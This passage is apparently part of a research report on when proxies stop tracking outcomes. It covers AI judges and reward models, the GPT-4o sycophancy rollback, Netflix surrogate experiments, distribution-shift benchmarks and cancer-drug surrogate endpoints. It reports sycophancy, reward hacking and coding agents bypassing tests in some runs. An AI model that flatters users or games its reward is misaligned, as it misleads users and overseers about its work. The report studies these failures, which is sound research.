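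Landesberg and Narayan demonstrated this effect in another experiment, in which they had a judge predict which of two answers would win and varied how often the first answer won in the calibration data. In the test data, it won about 51% of the time. The predictions were 0.14 too low when it won 30% of the time in the calibration data, and 0.14 too high when it won 70% of the time.

Some of the 0.31 could also come from a lack of data. If the base policy rarely wrote terrible answers, the curve was fitted to few examples with the lowest scores. Landesberg and Narayan warn that the curve goes flat outside the range of scores in the labelled data.

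### When the costly labels also come from a model

The main experiment measured how well a small model can predict a stronger model's scores, not how well either agrees with people. The gap between a person's rating and the predicted label has two parts:

person − prediction = (person − GPT-5) + (GPT-5 − prediction).

The residual test checks only the second part. If GPT-5 and the judge both overrate confident answers, a policy that writes confidently can pass the test while people dislike its answers. The same company developed both models, so they could plausibly share this bias. The experiments by Gao and colleagues and by Aouad and colleagues have the same limitation, because their gold scores came from reward models.

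Landesberg and Narayan's test on programming problems avoids this difficulty because automatic tests determined whether the code was correct. When GPT-4o-mini judged its own programs, its calibrated scores were too high by an average of 0.065, an error unlikely to be due to chance. They advise against using a model to judge itself without running the residual test.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

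Human ratings can also be a poor proxy. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and explained what had gone wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals at once. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also changed how memory was used and added more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

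A small change in how reward signals are weighted can change which answer gets the higher reward. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.6 on the main signal and 0.7 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has a weight of 70% and user ratings 30%, the honest answer gets 0.63 and the flattering one 0.62. If the weight on user ratings rises to 40%, the honest answer gets 0.64 and the flattering one 0.66, so training starts to favour flattery.

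OpenAI's checks before the release did not stop it. The automatic evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured flattery. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, but OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The trial therefore relied partly on the same proxy as the training, so it could not check that proxy independently.

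The best warning came from expert testers, some of whom felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". OpenAI could have measured flattery before the release, since it had already discussed the risk in GPT-4o and its published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged flattery. It has since promised to add flattery tests to its release process and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the trials look good.

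Flattery that gets a thumbs-up without making the answer more useful is a bypass. If it encourages someone to make a harmful decision, it also has a side effect. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and does not say how much each change contributed, so user ratings are a likely contributor but not the proven cause.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the week of the withdrawal, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. As with Facebook's clickbait, people may like something at first and tire of it later. But the update was available too briefly to show whether users would have used ChatGPT less.

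### Training reward models to ignore a named feature

Some researchers try to prevent these failures by building causal assumptions into the reward model. In *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the designer names a feature that should not affect the score, such as length. Ideally, the reward model would give the same score to two answers that differ only in that feature. Such pairs are hard to write, so Wang and colleagues instead penalise the reward model during training if its scores are distributed differently for, for example, short and long answers.

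They tested the method by planting a flattering phrase, "Yes, you are right.", in the training data. It opened the preferred answer in 80% of pairs and the rejected answer in the other 20%. They then trained language models against different reward models and sampled 50 answers to each test question. With an ordinary reward model, the phrase appeared in all 50 answers for 93% of questions. The penalty reduced this share to 63%, and a version that compared scores separately among preferred and rejected answers reduced it to 20%.

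The separate comparison may have worked better because the phrase was correlated with correct answers in this dataset. Suppose a perfect reward model gives 1 to every preferred answer and 0 to every rejected one. Answers with the phrase then average 0.8 and answers without it average 0.2, so the simple penalty is above zero even though the model makes no mistakes. Among preferred answers alone, both groups average 1, so the penalty is zero.

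Neither version is always better. Wang and colleagues also trained models to classify reviews as positive or negative after making one topic misleadingly common in the positive ones. On film reviews, the separate comparison reduced the bias most, but average accuracy fell from about 74% to 59%. The simple penalty reduced the bias less but raised accuracy to 88%. On restaurant reviews, both versions reduced bias and greatly improved accuracy.

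*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates the reward model's internal representation of an answer into causal and non-causal parts. On mathematics problems, the average reward hardly varied with answer length.

### Training reward models on features that matter

It is hard to name every irrelevant feature, so Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, list the relevant ones instead. Their method, Crome, assumes that the quality of an answer depends only on the question and on a few attributes, such as factual accuracy and relevance. A language model lists these attributes and then writes two kinds of additional training examples:

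- In a causal pair, one answer is a rewritten version of the other with a single attribute made better or worse. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.
- In a neutral pair, two answers appear under an unrelated question. Neither is relevant, so the reward model learns to score them equally, however much they differ in length or style.

Crome did better than earlier methods on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models prefer the better of two answers. In the best case, its accuracy was 87.8%, compared with 82.5% for RRM, which also adds artificial comparisons, and 81.2% for ordinary training. Most of the improvement over RRM came from questions about safety and reasoning. On difficult chat questions, Crome did worse than RRM in three of six comparisons.

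Srivastava and colleagues also used the reward models to choose the best of 32 answers. GPT-4 rated Crome's choice better than an ordinary reward model's in 45% of cases, worse in 22% and equal in the rest. Because GPT-4 is also an AI judge, these figures could partly reflect preferences it shares with Crome.

### What happens when nobody listed the feature

Wang and colleagues' penalty applies only to the features that a designer names. If the designer names only length, the language model can still learn to raise its score with confident wording. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that, in models trained directly on comparisons, a correction for length did not relieve over-optimisation and might have made it worse. Length was clearly not the only weakness, which suggests that fixing one feature may not be enough, although that correction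 was not Wang and colleagues' method.

Crome does not need a list of irrelevant features, and one test altered examples in ways that its training had not targeted. The alterations included paraphrases, odd punctuation and irrelevant text or code, none of which should affect which answer is better. Crome's accuracy was 19.8% lower on the altered examples than on RewardBench, while RRM's was 21.5% lower. Crome was more accurate than RRM on most kinds of alteration, but the similar drops suggest that much of the sensitivity to irrelevant features remained.

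Leaving out a relevant attribute causes a different problem. If the list for medical questions omits warnings about drug interactions, Crome creates no causal pairs about them, and the reward model can learn their importance only from the original comparisons, which may seldom include them. A policy could then gain reward by dropping the warnings to make room for other things, making its answers more dangerous as a side effect.

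The mathematical argument for Crome also assumes that changing a relevant attribute never changes an irrelevant one. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail, since making an answer clearer may also make it longer. They intend the neutral pairs to compensate by showing the same difference in length where clarity no longer matters.

Choosing the best of 32 answers is also a mild test of a reward model. The KL divergence is ln 32 − 31/32, or about 2.5, by the formula Gao and colleagues use for best-of-n sampling, compared with about 10 for the best of 60,000. Stronger optimisation is more likely to turn up a rare feature that the reward model overrates.

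Designers can test whether a suspected feature affects a reward model's scores by varying it at random. Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes assigning response templates at random so that format varies independently of content. If the scores then change with the format, format is affecting them directly. Unlike this test, the residual test does not require anyone to identify the feature first, because new labels can show that a policy's scores are too high even if nobody knows why. It works only once the new policy has produced answers to label, and only if the labels do not share the reward model's mistake.

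## How often the link changes, compared with how often inputs shift

Researchers studied many of the cases so far because something had gone wrong, so these cases can't show how often the link between a proxy and an outcome breaks. Calculating a rate would require three things that no existing study has: a list of proxies drawn up without knowledge of how they turned out, the eventual outcome for each, and a way to tell whether each failure came from a mechanism change, an input shift or chance.

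| Evidence | Defined set of cases | Outcomes known | Causes identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions from census and traffic data | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Experiments at Netflix | Yes | For 63 days | No |
| Opinions of platform experts | No | In some cases | In some cases |
| US accelerated approvals of cancer drugs | Yes | For about two thirds | No |

### Splitting the loss when a model moves to a new place

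The best evidence on causes comes from prediction models. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduces WhyShift, a set of tests in which a model learns from data on one place or year and then makes predictions about another. Three of the five tasks use US census data to predict whether people earn at least $50,000, have recently moved house, or have public health insurance. The other two predict whether a road accident is severe and whether a taxi ride takes more than half an hour.

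The researchers split each loss of accuracy with the method of Cai and colleagues, which compares two places on the kinds of cases that are common in both. With samples of equal size, it works as follows:

1. A second model learns to guess from the inputs which place a case came from.
2. Each case gets a weight equal to the estimated probability that it came from the other place. A Californian whose record looks 95% likely to be from California gets a weight of only 0.05.
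3. The weighted samples now have the same mix of inputs, so any difference in the original model's error rate between them counts as changed dependence. The rest of the loss counts as input shift.

| Prediction | Trained on | Tested on | Fall in accuracy, in points | Share from changed dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long taxi ride | New York City | Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income | California | Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
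| Moved house | Mississippi | Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public insurance | Nebraska | Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Severe accident | California | Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public insurance | New York, 2010 | New York, 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |

Liu and colleagues chose these six pairs to illustrate a wide range, so their average does not estimate what is typical. To check the method, they also created an input shift by changing the mix of ages within California. Accuracy fell by 11.2 points, and the method correctly attributed none of the fall to a change in how outcomes depend on inputs.

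The Puerto Rico case shows how much the split between link changes and input shifts depends on what the records include. About 41% of the Californians in the data earned $50,000 or more, compared with 11% of the Puerto Ricans. The largest differences between people with similar records were among college graduates in jobs such as management, finance and education. Liu and colleagues guessed that language might matter in these jobs, so they added census data on how well each person spoke English. With that data, accuracy fell by 2.1 points instead of 10.3.

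As with the expert and novice writers, adding a variable turned most of a mechanism change into an input shift. English may affect pay directly, or the English column may stand in for other differences between the two economies. Adding the same column made no significant difference when the researchers tested the Californian models on South Dakota, so a variable that helps in one comparison may not help in another.

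### What the 87% figure means

Liu and colleagues report that changes in how outcomes depend on inputs caused more than half of the loss in 87.2% of the pairs whose accuracy fell by over 8 points. The figure in the paper's introduction is 80%, with no explanation for the difference.

The denominator is also unclear. The paper reports that accuracy fell by more than 8 points in 169 pairs, but 169 is also the total number of pairs in the six settings in the table. That total includes New York in 2010 and 2017, where accuracy fell by only 6.4 points. Also, no whole number of pairs out of 169 comes to 87.2%. The true number of large falls was probably smaller. For example, 41 pairs out of 47 would be 87.2%, and 33 out of 47 would match the paper's other figure, that changed dependence accounted for more than 60% of the loss in 70.2% of pairs.

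If 47 of the 169 pairs had large falls, changed dependence was the main cause in 41 of them, or 24% of all pairs. This is much less alarming than 87%, but the two figures are compatible because the 87% is a share of only the pairs with large falls.

Both figures also depend on which pairs the researchers compared. Earlier tests often compared demographic groups within one dataset, for example by training a model on white men and testing it on non-white women. In five widely used tests, Liu and colleagues found that such a model did only slightly worse than the best model trained on the second group itself, so the link between inputs and outcomes was mostly the same in both groups. Researchers would therefore conclude that mechanism changes are rare if they sampled demographic groups, but common if they sampled distant places.

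A later version of *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, revised 2025) extended the tests to eight datasets and 172 pairs and still found changed dependence to be the most common kind of shift. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared every state with every other on the three census tasks, which gave 7,650 pairs, and also attributed the losses mainly to changed dependence. But its charts show only the 500 pairs in each task with the largest losses from changed dependence, and all the pairs come from the same 51 places, so they are far from 7,650 independent observations.

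One of their results suggests that severe changes are concentrated in a minority of state pairs. On the insurance task, they adjusted a model using 32 labelled examples from the new state. Its score rose by an average of 1.2 points across all 2,550 pairs, but by 5.4 points in the 500 pairs where the dependence changed most. This implies that the other 2,050 pairs gained only about 0.2 points on average. For most pairs, there seems to be little that a few local examples could correct.

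*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* gives a different explanation for similar losses. Across 15 tasks in areas such as finance, education and health care, the loss of accuracy was closely related to changes in how common each outcome was. This doesn't contradict WhyShift, because an outcome can become more common through a shift in inputs or a change in the link. For example, more people in a new state may have public insurance because more of them are poor or because the state's rules are more generous.

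### How the method itself can miscount

Oda (2026), in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, proposes a more direct test for changed dependence. One model guesses which of two datasets a case came from using only its inputs, and another model also sees the outcome. If the dependence is the same in both datasets, knowing the outcome shouldn't help. The measure is therefore the reduction in prediction error,

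D = error with inputs only − error with inputs and outcome,

where the error is the average log loss, a standard penalty for confident wrong guesses. D lies between 0 and ln 2, or about 0.693. If the two datasets have the same mix of inputs and the inputs fully determine the outcome, D divided by ln 2 is the share of cases whose outcome has changed. A value of 0.21 would mean that about 30% had changed.

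Some older methods wrongly count input shift as mechanism change. They train a model on each dataset and test it on the other, but a model does badly on inputs unlike any it has seen, even if the mechanism is the same. In one of Oda's simulations, the mechanism never changed, but the score from this kind of test rose from 0.001 to 0.346 as the two sets of inputs moved apart, while D stayed within 0.002 of zero. Across 202 pairs of datasets, D perfectly separated mechanism changes from input shifts, as did one other method that estimates the same quantity.

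The opposite mistake, missing a real change in the rule, is harder to avoid. When the inputs alone are nearly enough to identify which dataset a case came from, the outcome can add little information. If the inputs already reduce the error by 0.6, for example, D can be at most 0.693 − 0.6 = 0.093, however much the rule has changed. Oda therefore treats a low D as inconclusive when the inputs barely overlap.

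Cai and colleagues' method has a similar limitation. When cases are new or much more common in the second place, it counts losses on them as input shift, because the first place has too few similar cases for comparison. If the rule differs for those cases, the method undercounts mechanism change. This matters for reward proxies because strong optimisation tends to produce cases unlike earlier ones.

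A large share attributed to changed dependence can also come from how data are defined and recorded. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* considers a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital. The dependence could appear to change because two groups of patients really differ, because hospitals define or measure the outcome differently, or because the records omit something relevant. The paper's method estimates how much each variable contributes to the change and gives a confidence interval for each estimate, which WhyShift's percentages lack.

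An average can also hide a break. If a change in dependence raises accuracy for half of a population and lowers it equally for the other half, average accuracy stays the same. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* therefore tests whether any subgroup has a large loss of accuracy before trying to explain the loss. Counting breaks with such tests would give a higher number than counting them with averages.

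### From prediction tasks to optimised proxies

In all these tests, a model makes predictions and nobody acts on them. For example, Californians didn't change their education or working hours to raise their predicted income. The tests can therefore show how much the link between inputs and outcomes varies from place to place, but they include no bypasses by people or machines trying to raise a score.

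Liu and colleagues expect the link between inputs and labels to change less in vision and language tasks, because a picture or a text usually contains most of what is needed to label it. For example, a photograph of a dog shows a dog in any country. But a census record leaves out most of what determines someone's income, so people with identical records can have very different chances of earning $50,000.

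This is a reason for optimism about image classifiers, but less so about reward proxies for language models. An AI judge may read the whole answer, but the developer who relies on its score sees only that number and perhaps the answer's length. The score is therefore more like a very short census record than a photograph. Two answers with the same score can differ in accuracy, tone and usefulness, just as two people with the same census record can differ in their command of English.

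### Two weeks against two months at Netflix

Platforms have better evidence on what happens when someone acts on a proxy. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) asked whether Netflix would make the same decisions after 14 days of an experiment as after 63, in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*. They used 1,098 test versions of the algorithms that personalise what members see. For each member, they used a simple formula to predict the 63-day average of a measure from its values over the first 14 days.

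The prediction and the full 63 days of data led to the same statistical conclusion (better, worse or no clear effect) for about 95% of the versions. But the full data showed no clear effect for about 79% of versions, so always answering "no clear effect" would have been right 79% of the time. The figures are also slightly inconsistent. The prediction found no clear effect for 86.5% of versions, so the two must have disagreed on at least 7.5%, which is more than the 5% that 95% agreement allows.

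The results for actual launches are more informative. Suppose Netflix launches every version with a statistically significant benefit, and 100 versions would pass after 63 days. The 14-day prediction would select about 82 versions, including 65 of those 100, for a recall of 65% and a precision of 79%. The other 17 would have no significant benefit after 63 days, but none of the mistaken launches in the real data was significantly harmful.

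This is good evidence that harmful reversals are uncommon in such experiments, but not that they never happen. If the predicted effect was not significant in 86.5% of 1,098 versions, it was significant in about 148, and negative in some of those. Even if all 148 had been launched and none had caused harm, the true rate of harm could be as high as 2%. The actual upper limit is higher, because several versions often came from the same experiment and shared a control group.

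The proxy was also an easy one, because it was an early reading of the outcome itself rather than a different measure such as clicks, and the first 14 days made up 22% of the 63-day average it was used to predict. Some reversals may also take longer than 63 days to appear. In the illustrative curve for Facebook's clickbait experiment, the effect turned negative only after 2.6 months, so a 63-day experiment would still have shown a gain.

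Zhang and colleagues argue that shorter tests are worthwhile anyway. With a recall of 65%, Netflix would need about 53% more experiments to find the same number of improvements, but it could run up to four times as many in the same period. For a company choosing between many small changes, an imperfect proxy may be better than an outcome that takes a long time to measure. The argument is weaker where one bad launch could do serious damage, because extra experiments don't undo the damage.

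### What experts on platform experiments have seen

Sigerson and colleagues describe a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most of the experts did not think effects commonly change sign between the short and the long run. They also thought published work exaggerates the problem, because reversals are more interesting to read about. They identified three areas where reversals are more likely: changes to how a platform judges the quality or relevance of content, aggressive attempts to make money from game players, and some pricing experiments.

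The experts' opinion deserves some weight because they have seen many unpublished experiments, and Microsoft's researchers also knew of no clear reversal. But the experts could report only reversals that someone had measured, and most experiments end within weeks. Sigerson and colleagues say that systematic public evidence is scarce.

A count of reversals would also miss most mechanism changes. When Pinterest tested badges, the number of daily users rose by 7% soon after the experiment began, but the gain later shrank by nearly two thirds, to 2.5%. At the music service Pandora, the effects of changing the number of advertisements could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months. A company that relied on the early figures would get the direction right in both cases but could still misjudge whether the change was worth making.

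### How surrogate trials compare with trials of real benefits

Medicine has the longest record of checking proxies against outcomes. *Surrogate endpoints in trials* (Ciani, Manyara and colleagues, 2022) cites an analysis that compared trials whose main measure was a surrogate with trials that measured something patients care about, such as survival. The surrogate trials reported larger benefits, with a ratio of odds ratios of 1.46 (95% confidence interval 1.05 to 2.04). If trials measuring patient outcomes found that a type of treatment multiplied the odds of a good result by 1.2, surrogate trials would typically report about 1.75 (1.2 × 1.46).

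This shows that readers should discount surrogate results, but it doesn't show that 46% of the benefit was lost because the link broke. The interval is wide, and the two groups of trials may have tested different kinds of treatment. Treatments also often have a larger effect on their immediate targets than on later outcomes. A drug that greatly lowers blood pressure and slightly lowers mortality may be working as doctors expect.

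Reviews of cancer surrogates measure the link more directly. They plot each past trial as a point, with the drug's effect on the surrogate on one axis and its effect on survival on the other. If the points lie close to a line, a new drug's effect on the surrogate should predict its effect on survival well. Kemp and Prasad (2017), in *Surrogate endpoints in oncology*, cite a review of 65 pairings, each between a surrogate and survival in a particular kind of cancer. The correlation was weak (0.7 or less) in 52% of them, medium in 25% and strong (at least 0.85) in 23%.

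A correlation of 0.7 means differences in the surrogate explain only 0.7², or 49%, of the differences in survival. One of the best surrogates, how long colon cancer patients stay disease-free after surgery, explained 90% of the differences in survival across 15 trials. The disappearance of all visible tumour explained only 24% across 12 trials.

These correlations measure how well surrogates predict outcomes, not how often a mechanism changes. A weak correlation can mean that different drugs work through different mechanisms, but small trials and similar drugs can also produce one by chance. Only five of 36 studies of this kind had searched thoroughly for relevant trials, and those five could get the necessary figures from only 352 of 684 trials.

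Many surrogates in use have never had such a check. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved 55 uses of cancer drugs on the basis of surrogates between 2009 and 2014. For 36 of these, Kemp and Prasad report no study of how well the surrogate predicted survival across trials. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* found a similar gap in more recent British decisions. It reviewed selected cancer appraisals by NICE, the body that advises the National Health Service on which treatments to fund. The appraisals reported a measure of association for only 6 of 37 surrogate endpoints.

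### Counting cancer drugs that failed after approval

Since 1992, the FDA's accelerated approval programme has let companies sell drugs for serious diseases if a surrogate is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The companies must then run further trials to confirm the benefit. The programme provides a complete list of cases in which a regulator acted on a proxy, which most fields lack.

Two recent studies followed up these approvals, counting each use of a drug separately. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* covers 167 uses approved from 1992 to 2022. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* covers 90 uses approved from 2012 to 2020, and reports the FDA's decision and whether there was evidence of longer survival. Kemp and Prasad cite an older count of 36 cancer drugs approved on surrogates, including some approved through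 the ordinary route.

| Measure of success | Succeeded | Failed | Unknown | Failures among known results | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA confirmation, 167 uses | 102 | 31 | 34 | 23% | 19–39% |
| FDA confirmation, 90 uses | 51 | 16 | 23 | 24% | 18–43% |
| Longer survival, the same 90 uses | 27 | 30 | 33 | 53% | 33–70% |
| Longer survival, 36 older approvals | 5 | 18 | 13 | 78% | 50–86% |

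The last column shows the failure rate if every unknown case turned out well, and if every one turned out badly. The choice of outcome affects the failure rate even more than the unknown cases do. For the same 90 uses, the failure rate among known results is 24% when judged by the FDA's standard and 53% when judged by survival.

The two standards differ because full approval doesn't require proof that patients live longer. The FDA had confirmed 51 of the 90 uses, but only 27 had evidence of longer survival, so at least 24 of the confirmed uses had none. Some of those drugs may help patients in other ways, such as by relieving symptoms. But about half of the FDA's ordinary cancer approvals between 2009 and 2014 also relied on surrogates, so a drug can be confirmed by doing well on a second proxy.

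A trial may fail to show a clear improvement in survival because the drug doesn't work, because the trial was too small, or because patients in the control group later took the drug. None of these studies separates its failures by cause.

Proxies sometimes fail even when the mechanism hasn't changed. The FDA gives accelerated approval to drugs that did well in early trials, and some of those drugs did well partly by luck, so regressional Goodhart alone would produce some disappointing drugs every year.

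It is hard to assign a cause in individual cases. The breast cancer drug everolimus delayed tumour growth by 6.5 months in one trial but did not extend survival. Kemp and Prasad suspect that patients with severe side effects dropped out of the measurement, which would have left healthier patients in the drug group and made the delay look longer. If so, part of the effect was a bypass, because the drug changed who was measured. But they base this on a reanalysis with different assumptions about the missing patients, so the delay may have been real without extending survival.

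### Biases in both directions

Early counts of approvals probably make drugs look better than they are. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* studied 102 uses that later received full approval and found that the most beneficial drugs tended to finish their confirmatory trials soonest. In the larger group of 167, the median time was 3.1 years to full approval and 3.8 years to withdrawal. The unresolved cases may therefore include a higher proportion of failures than the resolved ones.

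On platforms, selection skews the sample of long experiments in both directions. Sigerson and colleagues report that teams usually end an ordinary experiment early if its effect is very large, whether good or bad. Few long experiments therefore show dramatic effects, especially obviously bad ones. Companies also reserve their long-term holdouts for the most important changes. Whether a proxy holds for those changes may be poor evidence of whether it holds for thousands of minor ones.

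Selective publication can distort the apparent reversal rate much more. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 experiments reverse, and that companies publish 10% of the reversals but only 0.1% of the other results. The public would then see 10 reversals and about 10 other experiments. About half of the published cases would be reversals, although the true rate was 1%.

Other reversals are missing from the public record because companies never detect them. If a company keeps a long-term holdout for only 2% of those 10,000 changes, it will detect about two of the 100 reversals. The other 98 will look like successful launches because the company kept no users on the old version for comparison. The public record can therefore exaggerate the share of changes that reverse while containing only a tiny fraction of the reversals that occurred.

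Even a perfect count would apply only to the policies and proxies it included. Coding agents come closest to having a measured bypass rate, because testers can review every run. In the December 2026 figures, that rate ranged from under 1% to over 60% of runs on the same scenarios, so an average across those agents would describe none of them well.

Sigerson and colleagues call for a systematic catalogue of how the effects of major and ordinary changes develop over time. Such a catalogue could show how often the mechanism changes only if its compilers chose experiments at random before anyone saw the results, and had enough information about users to separate a change in their behaviour from a change in who was using the product.

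## Causal conditions for a proxy to hold under a new treatment or policy

A new drug or ranking change can raise its proxy and still fail on the outcome. Whether it does depends on how the action, the proxy and the outcome affect one another, so counts of past failures can't show what will happen next time. Statisticians have worked out causal conditions that make a proxy reliable, but nobody can check the most important ones from data on the proxy alone.

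### Prentice's criteria

An influential definition comes from the biostatistician Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*. A measurement is a surrogate if a valid test of whether treatments differ in their effect on it is also a valid test of whether they differ in their effect on the outcome. In practice this requires two things:

- The surrogate predicts the outcome.
- Among patients with the same surrogate history, the outcome does not depend on which treatment they received.

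The second requirement is hard to meet. Prentice considers using advanced breast cancer as a surrogate for death in trials of screening. Screened and unscreened women must have the same death rate, both among those without an advanced cancer and among those with one. The first condition requires a definition of "advanced" broad enough to cover every cancer with more than a minimal risk, while the second calls for a narrow definition.

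Whether a measure meets the definition of a surrogate also depends on the treatments being compared. Blood pressure may be a surrogate for heart disease when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but it is unlikely to be one when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Prentice thought it was impractical to look for a surrogate that worked for every treatment.

Ellenberg's *Surrogate endpoints* (1993) gives examples of surrogates that overstated a treatment's benefit and surrogates that missed it. High doses of the hormone diethylstilbestrol shrank prostate tumours and delayed the disease, but patients lived longer on a low dose or a placebo, almost certainly because the drug damaged the heart. Interferon gamma protected people with a rare immune disease from serious infections, but the laboratory markers that were supposed to explain its benefit did not change.

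### Why data on the proxy are not enough

A linear model makes the problem easier to see. Let a be the treatment's effect on the proxy, b the effect of one unit of the proxy on the outcome, and d the treatment's effect on the outcome by all other paths. Then

effect on outcome = a × b + d.

The table compares an old treatment with two new ones that raise the proxy by the same amount.

| Treatment | a | b | d | Effect on outcome |
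|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old treatment | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| New treatment with a side effect | 2 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| New treatment with a weaker link | 2 | 0.1 | 0 | +0.2 |

A trial that measures only the proxy finds a = 2 in all three cases. A larger trial would give a more precise estimate of a but no information about b or d. If b is 0.5, the treatment does harm whenever d is below −1. Measures of resilience are meant to estimate how likely that is. Mendelian randomisation can help to estimate b, but not the d of a particular drug.

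Even with data on the outcome, it is hard to separate the paths by which a treatment affects it. In *Uncovering Causal Mechanisms*, Chetty and Imai (2025) discuss a study of Taiwanese families whose first child was a girl. If the second child was a boy, he might take resources from his sister, but the parents might also have fewer children afterwards, leaving more for her. In total, having a second-born brother raised her chance of going to university by about 0.2 percentage points. A standard analysis attributed nearly all of this to family size. Another analysis, which used twin births as a natural experiment, found almost the same total but estimated an effect of +2.2 points through family size and −2.0 points by other paths.

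A treatment can also meet Prentice's criteria when the proxy has no effect on the outcome at all. Suppose T is 1 for treated patients and 0 for the rest, U is an unrecorded cause, and

M = 2T + U, Y = T + 0.5U.

The outcome Y is then exactly half the proxy M for everyone, treated or not, so treatment adds no information once M is known. But changing M alone would not affect Y, so a second drug that raised M by 2 without the first drug's separate benefit would leave Y unchanged. The proxy would predict the first drug's benefit perfectly but would wrongly predict a benefit from the second. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that comparing patients with the same surrogate value is different from setting the surrogate in an experiment, because the surrogate and the outcome may share causes.

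### Conditions that rule out the surrogate paradox

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) defined the surrogate paradox in *Criteria for surrogate end points* and showed that it could still occur with proxies that met earlier criteria. In their invented example, a heart drug affects the outcome only through the proxy, but patients belong to two unrecorded groups. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2016) reproduce the example in *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities*.

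| Group | Share of patients | Drug's effect on the chance of a good proxy | Good proxy's effect on the chance of a good outcome | Drug's effect on the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | −19 points | +98 points | −18.6 points |
| Second | 70% | +97 points | +1 point | +1.0 point |
| Average | | +62.2 points | +30.1 points | −4.9 points |

Multiplying the two average effects predicts a benefit of 18.7 points, but the drug does harm. As with the blood marker in the first section, the drug improves the proxy mostly in people whose outcomes hardly depend on it. The linear formula needs an extra term here because, when a and b vary together, the average of a × b differs from the product of their averages.

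Chen and colleagues address this by setting conditions on the unrecorded causes. When there is no side effect, it is enough that, at every value of those causes, the treatment never makes a good proxy less likely and a better proxy never makes the outcome worse. The first group above violates this. Yin and colleagues point out that such conditions can't be tested because they involve causes nobody has observed.

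VanderWeele's conditions, published in 2013, also allow for side effects. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* reports his three questions for judging whether a proxy might mislead. They cover the situations described in the first section: direct harm from the treatment, shared causes of the proxy and outcome, and a treatment that changes the proxy in different people from those whose outcome depends on it. If all three seem unlikely, a researcher can be more confident in the proxy, but this relies on judgement rather than a test.

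A related set of conditions uses only quantities that a full trial could measure. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists them:

1. Patients with a higher proxy tend to have better outcomes.
2. The treatment shifts the whole distribution of the proxy upwards, or at least never downwards.
3. At each value of the proxy, treated patients do at least as well as untreated ones.

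To see why these conditions are sufficient, we can start by giving the untreated group the treated group's proxy values while keeping the untreated success rate for each value. The average outcome can't fall, because of the first two conditions. We then replace the untreated success rates with the treated ones, which gives the treated group's actual average. The average can't fall at this step either, because of the third condition.

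The third condition is the obstacle for a new treatment, because checking it requires outcomes from treated patients, and a researcher who had those outcomes could measure the benefit directly. The condition fails in Chen and colleagues' example. Among patients with a bad proxy, 97% of the untreated have a good outcome but only 10% of the treated do, because nearly all treated patients whose proxy stays bad come from the vulnerable first group.

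Yin and colleagues found a test that needs no outcome data from the new treatment. It uses the proxy results from the new trial, proxy and outcome data from earlier untreated patients, and an estimate of the proxy's average effect on the outcome. If there is no side effect, the paradox is impossible when that average effect exceeds a certain threshold. In the example, the threshold is the share of treated patients with a bad proxy plus the share of untreated patients with both a good proxy and a good outcome, or 7.0% + 30.2% = 37.2%. The actual effect is positive but only 30.1 points, so the test correctly does not rule out harm.

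### The surrogate index

If one proxy misses part of a treatment's effect, several together may capture it. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine early measurements into a single prediction of the outcome. Their method uses data from an experiment that records the treatment and the early measurements, and older records that contain the same measurements and the eventual outcome.

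1. In the older records, researchers fit a formula that predicts the outcome from the early measurements.
2. They use the formula to predict the outcome of each person in the experiment.
3. The difference between the treated and untreated groups' average predictions is the estimated long-term effect.

Suppose each extra point in mathematics predicts a graduation rate 0.4 percentage points higher, and each extra point in reading predicts a rate 0.2 percentage points higher. If smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 3 points and reading scores by 5, the estimated effect on graduation is 3 × 0.4 + 5 × 0.2 = 2.2 percentage points.

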